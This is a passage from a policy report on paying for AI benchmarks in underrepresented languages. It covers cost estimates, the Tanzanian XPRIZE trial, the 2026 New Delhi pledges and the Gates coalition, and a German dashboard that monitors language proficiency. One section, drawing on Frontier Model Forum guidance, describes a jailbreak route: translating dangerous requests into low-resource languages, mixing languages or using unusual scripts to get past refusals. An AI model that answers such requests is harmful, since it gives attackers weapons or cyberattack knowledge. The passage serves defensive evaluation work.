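| Ten hours of test speech in each language | $2.2 million |
| Replacing a fifth of both every year for ten years | $7.4 million |
| Total | $11.1 million |

The first row is almost exactly a thousandth of the vaccine fund, and the total is less than 1% of it. The total is probably too low, because it leaves out the salaries of the people who run the project, and because qualified translators were easier to find for those eight languages than they would be for the 300th. Questions written from scratch would also cost more than translated ones. But even if the work cost five times as much, it would come to about $56 million, less than 4% of the vaccine fund.

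For sums like these, setting up and running a commitment could cost more than it saves. Gavi's evaluators found that the vaccine commitment's complex legal structure imposed high costs on everyone involved, and the World Bank had to guarantee the donors' promises. A donor with $11 million could hire teams directly and withhold the final payment until independent speakers had checked a sample.

Small teams are already building tests without a guaranteed buyer. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes a plan to translate 600 English sentences into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two Namibian languages, and keep some of them secret. It expands an earlier version of 423 sentences, which had too few examples of each kind of difficulty and too much casual conversation. At $1 to $2 per translation, the new version would cost between $1,200 and $2,400. A small grant would help this team more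 than a place in an international market.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also favoured paying directly in a study for the funder Coefficient Giving of obstacles to AI projects in poorer countries. It rated paying local teams to create data above buying datasets that organisations already hold, though its scores are the subjective judgments of three researchers. It also estimated that donors had committed about $302 million to socially useful AI in these countries since 2017, or $33 million a year. At that rate, donors would take about 45 years to match the size of the vaccine fund.

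*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that governments treat local-language data as infrastructure, set up regional centres to test AI systems, and train the officials who buy them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls for public institutes like NIST to build and maintain tests of the most advanced AI, independently of the companies that make it, and to pay expert evaluators more than the market does. Permanent budgets would let such institutes maintain their tests, which a one-off purchase doesn't pay for.

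### A prize tested in Tanzanian villages

Pull funding has worked for the harder task of finding out whether software can teach children who have no school. The Global Learning XPRIZE, announced in 2014 and run by the XPRIZE Foundation, offered $15 million from Elon Musk for tablet software with which children could teach themselves basic reading, writing and arithmetic. EdSurge's *The 5-Year, $15 Million Global Learning XPRIZE Competition Is Over* (2019) reports that 198 teams applied. In September 2017 the organisers chose five finalists, gave each $1 million and field-tested their software. The remaining $10 million was for the team whose software produced the largest gains.

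The test ran for 15 months in remote Tanzanian villages. Google donated the tablets, according to *US, UK teams share $10M XPRIZE award for child literacy* (2019). The Tanzanian government, UNESCO and the World Food Programme ran the trial, and independent researchers assessed the children before and after it, according to onebillion (2019), a non-profit finalist. CMU Robotics Institute (2019), home of another finalist, reports that more than 2,700 children in 170 villages took part. Before the test, 74% had reportedly never attended school and more than 90% could not read a single word.

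XPRIZE's *Global Learning* gives lower figures of 2,500 tablets in 141 villages. The difference is probably comparison villages that received no tablets, because *Toward Learning at Scale in Developing Countries* (McReynolds, Naderzad and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial as controlled.

onebillion and Kitkit School tied for first place, so each received $5 million in 2019. The $15 million in total prize money comes to about $5,600 per child in the trial, not counting the tablets and fieldwork. The cost per child in the trial is a poor measure of value, because much of the money paid for software that other children could use afterwards. The organisers published the code of all five programs in Swahili and English, with instructions for adapting them to other languages.

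XPRIZE reports that onebillion now works in 17 countries, reaches 750,000 children and plans to reach 3.5 million in Malawi by 2029. These are the organiser's figures for its own prize, and they show that people kept using the software but don't measure how much the children learned. Education Next's *Taking Tablet Learning Global* reported combined results for the five finalists before the winners' separate results had come out in detail. McReynolds and colleagues, who built the finalist RoboTutor, later analysed its test scores and usage logs and described which of their assumptions had failed in the villages.

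The trial measured what children learned, including from tablets they might ignore or break, and translated exam questions could not have produced this evidence. But the prize paid for only one round, so a developer with a better reading program in 2026 would have to find villages, tablets and assessors again, whereas FIND can reuse its tuberculosis X-rays.

### Buying services that pass the test

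The XPRIZE paid its winners once, regardless of how many children later used their software. An advance market commitment could pay for continued use. A donor would fund the test set directly, then promise to buy any service that passes the test. The test would set a standard for new services, much as WHO's recommendation set one that new brands of tuberculosis software have to match. The table shows how a donor might adapt the vaccine contract to a telephone service that gives farming advice in a poorly served language. The prices for the farming service are invented.

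| Part of the contract | Vaccine | Farming service |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Technical criteria, which a committee checks | Minimum score on a held-out test |
| Unit | One dose | One month's use by one farmer |
| Early price | $7.00 | $0.30 |
| Long-run price cap | $3.50 | $0.10 |
| Country's share | $0.20 | $0.02 |

A $4 million fund would pay the $0.20 top-up on 20 million months of use, enough for a million farmers for 20 months. At the prices above, a text and speech test would cost about $12,300, or 0.3% of the fund. The test would also need farming questions and local experts to judge the answers, but even at $200,000 it would take only 5% of the fund. If no service passed, the donor would lose only the cost of the test, and the next developer could still use the test. Kremer and colleagues point out that a product can meet its technical criteria and still be something nobody wants.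 A ministry that has to pay even two cents a month has a reason to check whether people want the service.

This arrangement suits AI services better than test sets, because nobody yet knows how to give reliable spoken advice in every small language. But UNICEF can count vaccine doses as they leave a warehouse, whereas a vendor can invent telephone calls, and AI now makes convincing fakes easy to produce. The donor would need to ring a random sample of farmers to check. A vendor could also tune its service to pass the test and neglect what the test leaves out, so the holder would have to replace questions regularly and raise the minimum score as systems improve.

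The amount of money should depend on how close a working service is. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, found that the best design differs markedly with a product's stage of development. Some language services are cheap to extend to new languages. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit that advises pregnant women and new mothers, told Rethink Priorities that it spent $50,000 learning to adapt a language model and then about $3,000 on each further language. Its models answer common questions and don't need to hold an open conversation. For a service like that, a ministry could sign a contract, and a $4 million promise would mostly reward a vendor for work it would have done for much less. Spoken medical advice in a language with almost no recorded speech is much further off and would justify a larger promise.

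Large AI companies would be best placed to win the money, as Pfizer and GSK were, because their models are closest to passing. Farmers might not mind which company provides the service, but a donor who wants local firms to compete would have to do more than reserve part of the fund for firms that enter late. It could also give them money in advance. The XPRIZE gave each finalist $1 million before the field test, and push funding helped Serum to develop its vaccine. A similar advance would expose the donor to some of the losses that pull funding avoids, but it would let a firm in Bamako pay its engineers until it had something to sell.

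## The 2026 pledges by AI companies and the Gates Foundation's partners

A vaccine maker can hold donors to an advance market commitment because it is a contract, but nobody can enforce a voluntary pledge. In 2026 AI companies made two such pledges that bear on test data for neglected languages. The first came out of a summit in New Delhi in February. The second came in September, when the Gates Foundation announced a coalition that aims to make AI tools work in the languages of 3.4 billion people.

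### The New Delhi commitments

India hosted the fourth in a series of global AI summits, where its electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, names eleven signatories, of which seven are foreign developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). Its list may be missing a twelfth, because it includes Anthropic twice and the minister called twelve people to the stage, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026).

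Under the first commitment, companies will publish anonymised data on how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs and skills. The second is called "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". A contextual evaluation tests a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a clinic in Bihar. The companies agreed to work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing in underrepresented languages and cultures, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). They kept "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

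That flexibility lets each company choose which languages to test, what questions to ask and how many questions to include. A company could also count work it had already done. OpenAI published IndQA, its test of Indian culture, before it signed, and Microsoft's researchers had already led Pariksha, the study in which local people judged chatbots' answers. Both projects were useful, but neither resulted from the pledge.

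The companies are due to publish their usage data by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The Asia Group gives no such date for the language tests. It expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7-backed scheme. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* describes a voluntary format for disclosing how organisations govern AI and manage its risks. A company could probably file such a report without giving its score in any Indian language. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the first round of reports, also noted that the format is broadly flexible. In March 2026 the OECD was piloting a second version, in which it could ask for results by language.

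### A coalition with a five-year goal

The Gates Foundation announced its coalition on 21 September 2026, with 60 signatories. They want an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak underrepresented languages to be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice" within five years. Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* sets out four areas of work:

- **Data:** open, shared language data that any developer can use.
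- **Tracking progress:** assessments and benchmarks that measure gains against the goal.
- **Tools:** models and applications that smaller developers can use too.
- **Safety:** practices that protect privacy, consent and communities' control of their data.

The joint text's most demanding phrase comes before this list, where the signatories see a need to "set benchmarks, and ensure model-makers use them". Doing this would address both the lack of tests and the fact that developers often ignore those that exist. But the text does not explain how a voluntary coalition could make a developer run a test.

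The signatories want AI to work "well enough for speakers to accomplish what matters to them", but their goal has no passing score. GPT-4o averaged 66 in African languages and 85 in English on the shorter AfroBench. The coalition could have claimed many of those languages' speakers in 2024 if it counted 66 as good enough, but far fewer if it required 85. Somebody has to turn the signatories' sensible standard into questions and scores.

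Counting people also favours big languages. One language with 100 million speakers adds as much to the total as a hundred languages with a million each, and costs far less to test. The cheapest way to reach 3.4 billion people is to start with the largest languages, and a signatory who did so might never reach the smallest. The GlobalBench scoreboard has a setting that gives small languages more weight, and the coalition could adopt something similar.

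Many signatories already make or pay for language data. They include Bhashini, AI4Bharat, Masakhane, Karya, Data Science Nigeria, the Mozilla Data Collective and Canada's IDRC, one of the Lacuna Fund's founders. The list of AI developers differs from the one in New Delhi:

| Pledge | Developers |
|---|---|
| Both | Amazon, Anthropic, BharatGen, Google, Microsoft, Sarvam |
| New Delhi only | Cohere, Gnani, Meta, Soket |
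| Coalition only | ElevenLabs, Mistral, NVIDIA, Zoom, and smaller developers such as Lelapa AI |
| New Delhi as a company, coalition through its foundation | OpenAI |

Meta's absence from the coalition is the most surprising, because the company paid for FLORES and BOUQuET, two of the tests that cover the most languages. Neither list names a Chinese developer.

The coalition will have a secretariat that keeps a record of what every member has promised, and the foundation may encourage members to take on the largest pieces of work still missing, according to *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026). The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, told Pollard that the partners were still working out how to govern the coalition. They expect to settle its structure, governance and lines of work over the coming year, one of the five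 set for the goal, according to *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (Gates Foundation, 2026).

### Money and results by December 2026

Neither pledge includes a funding amount, either for the whole group or for any signatory. The coalition's members agreed only to contribute according to their own resources and expertise.

Two large sums that appear in the same news reports and web pages as the coalition's funding are separate from it. A week before the launch, the Gates Foundation committed $1 billion to AI projects in health, education and small-scale farming. The foundation's *AI for Equity* also lists a $200 million partnership with Anthropic. Some of this money may pay for language data, since the foundation warned about mistranslation in its report on the $1 billion. In its example, a pregnant woman in Malawi says that her waters have broken,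 and a model translates this as "thrown away water". But the foundation has not announced what share, if any, will go to test sets. The plan costed earlier, for text and speech tests in 300 languages with ten years of upkeep, would cost about 1.1% of the $1 billion.

The foundation's AI page links to the coalition's commitment but reports no progress on it. The page was last updated on 9 November, only seven weeks after the launch, so this is weak evidence of delay. The companies that signed in New Delhi have had ten months to act on their pledges. At the summit, Anthropic announced tests for India with Karya, the farm advisory group Digital Green, and Adalat AI, which works with courts. Sarvam released language models for 22 Indian languages there, and Cohere's research arm released models for more than 70 languages. These are real additions, but the companies must have built the models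 before they signed the pledges.

At the summit, India's government also launched BODH, a platform where developers can test models on health data without seeing private details, according to The Asia Group. BODH resembles FIND's platform for tuberculosis X-rays and could host held-out medical tests. It was not part of the companies' pledge.

The most concrete result from members of the coalition is LINGUA Africa, a joint grant programme of Microsoft, the Gates Foundation, Masakhane and Google.org. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists 26 winning projects in more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages. Makerere University will record speech about maternal and child health in five languages, including Acholi and Dinka. HausaNLP, the group behind the Nigerian sentiment data, will adapt speech systems to four dialects of Hausa. Other teams will work on Tanzanian Sign Language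 and on Tjwao, a Zimbabwean language with very few speakers.

Most of these projects will produce training data or tools, and none of the 26 titles mentions a benchmark. The teams could turn some of the data into test data by setting it aside before anyone trains on it. Ten-hour speech tests in 50 languages would cost $365,000, at the $7,300 per test estimated earlier. Microsoft's page does not give the size of the grants, so it is unclear how much of the budget that would take.

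LINGUA Africa also shows why funders need to coordinate. Five of its 26 projects include Kiswahili and four include Hausa. The projects cover different subjects, so the overlap is not necessarily waste. But a single test could serve all five Kiswahili projects, and without one nobody will be able to tell which has the best speech recogniser.

### How far companies test in other languages

Uppadhyay and colleagues found that many model releases report no multilingual test. Some companies do test widely. OpenAI, for example, had people translate the exam-style test MMLU into 14 languages. But that is a small fraction of the roughly 7,000 languages spoken, and the company that pays for such a test chooses which languages to include.

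AI companies know that their products work better in some languages than in others. Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work on beneficial uses of AI, told Pollard that its products "lag in many African languages in particular". The admission is useful because Anthropic has good reason to sound confident, but it doesn't include the measurements that a clinic in Lusaka would need to choose a chatbot, such as how far each product lags in Bemba.

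Safety tests cover even fewer languages. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. According to the brief, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages, and tests for dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are mostly in English. Developers rarely train models to refuse harmful requests in other languages, and when they do, they choose a few well-resourced ones.

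This gap gives developers a reason other than sales to care about low-resource languages. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in isiZulu, an attacker anywhere can get the answer with a translation program. The attacker can also mix two languages in one sentence or write a language in an unusual script. A developer that fixes these weaknesses protects its English-speaking customers too, so the low purchasing power of isiZulu speakers matters less.

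The brief recommends that developers test fully in a few priority languages, test more lightly in a second group, and set a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. It recommends covering more languages when testing for attempts to get around a model's refusals, since an attacker can pick any language. But testing whether a model refuses to discuss nerve gas in isiZulu doesn't measure whether it gives good advice in that language about a sick calf. The Forum also advises, for good reasons, keeping these tests private, which means other people could not reuse them.

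Several of its recommendations also apply to ordinary tests. It warns against relying only on machine-translated English questions, or on an AI judge that nobody has checked in the language being tested. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and its partners in other governments had found that AI judges differed noticeably from human experts in several of ten languages, most in Japanese and Telugu.

The Forum also wants developers to report results for each language separately. A model that scores 90% in nine languages and 40% in a tenth averages 85%, and speakers of the tenth language could not tell from that average how badly the model serves them. Neither pledge requires developers to publish scores by language.

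### A German monitor that combines existing tests

An outside body can publish such scores without waiting for the companies. Germany's development ministry, its development agency GIZ and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence built a public dashboard that does this, described in *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025). The dashboard covers up to 200 languages. It checks for new models every day and tests them automatically, so its results keep up with new releases better than a printed study can.

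The Monitor consists almost entirely of existing tests, which cover translation, sorting sentences by topic, exam knowledge, science questions, arithmetic and the avoidance of common falsehoods. Because the tests use different scales, the makers rescale the results on each task so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If results on a task run from 20 to 80, a result of 65 becomes (65 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or 0.75. A model's Language Proficiency Score is the average of its rescaled results.

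Rescaling makes different tasks comparable, but if the range comes from the models in the comparison, adding a model can change the other models' scores. If a new model raised the top result in this example to 95, the rescaled score for the old result of 65 would fall from 0.75 to 0.60 although the old model had not changed. Anyone using the Monitor to measure progress towards a five-year goal would need to fix the range in advance.

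Pomerenke and colleagues used Google Translate on the questions and answers to fill gaps among the 100 most widely spoken languages. They did this for 61 languages in the exam test, 73 in the arithmetic test and 94 in the science test, which people have translated into only six languages. They accept that human translation is better. A low score on a machine-translated test may mean that the model is weak in the language or that the translated question made no sense. The difference matters to donors because the first problem calls for training data and the second for a translator.

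Tests in languages outside the top 100 depend mostly on FLORES+. Two of the six kinds of test, translation and topic sorting, use its sentences. If those sentences are poor, as Taguchi and colleagues found for Jinghpaw, both results are less reliable.

The Monitor cannot cover a language that has no test. Tjwao does not appear because it has no FLORES+ text and is far too small for the top 100. GlobalBench would give Tjwao a zero, which lowers the world average slightly, whereas the Monitor leaves it out of the average. The Monitor's average therefore probably overstates how well AI handles the world's languages, since languages without tests tend to be those it handles worst. To add Tjwao, somebody would have to pay Tjwao speakers for test questions.

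The published version also used only ten questions for each combination of model, task and language, to save computing costs. A model that gets 70% of questions right overall would usually get between four and nine out of ten, so a small difference between two models in one language could easily be due to chance. Averages over many models or languages are more reliable. The makers planned to use more questions once they had the computing power.

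They also asked four potential users for their opinions, one each from industry, a smaller company, the public sector and a non-profit. The four liked the simple design and the focus on languages outside Europe, but objected that academic tests do not necessarily predict how well a product works. Speakers have made the same complaint about FLORES.

The Monitor is the existing tool closest to what the coalition needs for its second area of work. Neither the German ministry nor GIZ is a signatory, though the coalition has invited others to join.

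### Arguments for and against relying on pledges

Pledges can be made faster than laws. Eleven developers could sign in New Delhi without a parliamentary vote, whereas the duties on test data in the EU's AI Act will not begin until December 2027 at the earliest. Pledges can also cover people outside Europe, whom the Act does not cover.

The signatories also control the models. An outside researcher can find that a chatbot misunderstands Wolof, but only its developer can retrain it or test the next version before release. Coordination is the third advantage. The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI, 2026), which works for a multilingual internet, joined the Gates Foundation's effort because it brings large developers and funders together in place of "scattered, individual efforts". CODI also warned that scale matters only if the signatories follow through, and called on developers to test in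 low-resource languages.

The pledges carry no penalty for signatories that do not follow through. Fortune (2026) described the New Delhi summit as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". The lack of agreed sums is just as serious, because it leaves the free-riding problem unsolved. Neither pledge binds its signatories to share costs, so each can wait for the others to pay and still get the good publicity.

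The sums are small enough that the companies could easily have stated them. If Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA alone split the $11.1 million plan for 300 languages, each would pay about $2.8 million over ten years. The need for such money is growing, because 26 of the world's 34 richest countries cut their development aid in 2025 (Pollard, 2026, *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI*).

Concern for reputation could partly substitute for a penalty. If the secretariat published a table of what each signatory had promised and delivered, a company that had delivered nothing would be embarrassed. But the joint text only commits signatories to reporting "as we achieve milestones", so they might not report a missed milestone.

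Critics also object that companies choose their own tests. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) report on a meeting their organisations held at the summit. They call the New Delhi pledge a "massive step forward", but fear that companies will treat it as a formality. A company could translate an English health test into Hindi, publish a good score and never ask about tuberculosis, which is common in India and rare in much of the West. Bhatia and colleagues want local experts to help design and run the tests, independent researchers to check the models, and companies to regularly publish detailed results and what they have fixed.

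The companies have a reasonable case for some flexibility. A tutor and a speech recogniser need different tests, and a single public test that everyone had to use would soon leak into training data. The risk of leaks is a reason to change the questions often and keep them secret, but it does not require each company to write its own test. NIST and FIND keep tests secret and run every vendor's software on the same material. The Frontier Model Forum partly agrees with the critics. It recommends questions written by native speakers and suggests that government AI safety institutes could recruit the speakers and store the tests securely. But its proposal covers only weapons and cyberattacks, so tests of farming advice would need a different host.

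Outside testers also need permission. Bhatia and colleagues report that some companies now give researchers access to their models but choose who gets it. They want companies to promise not to threaten legal action against researchers who test models in good faith, a protection that security researchers often have when they test ordinary software. Companies could also give testers free use of their models, as Google and OpenAI partly did for AfroBench. A company could offer both before the coalition agrees on how to govern itself.
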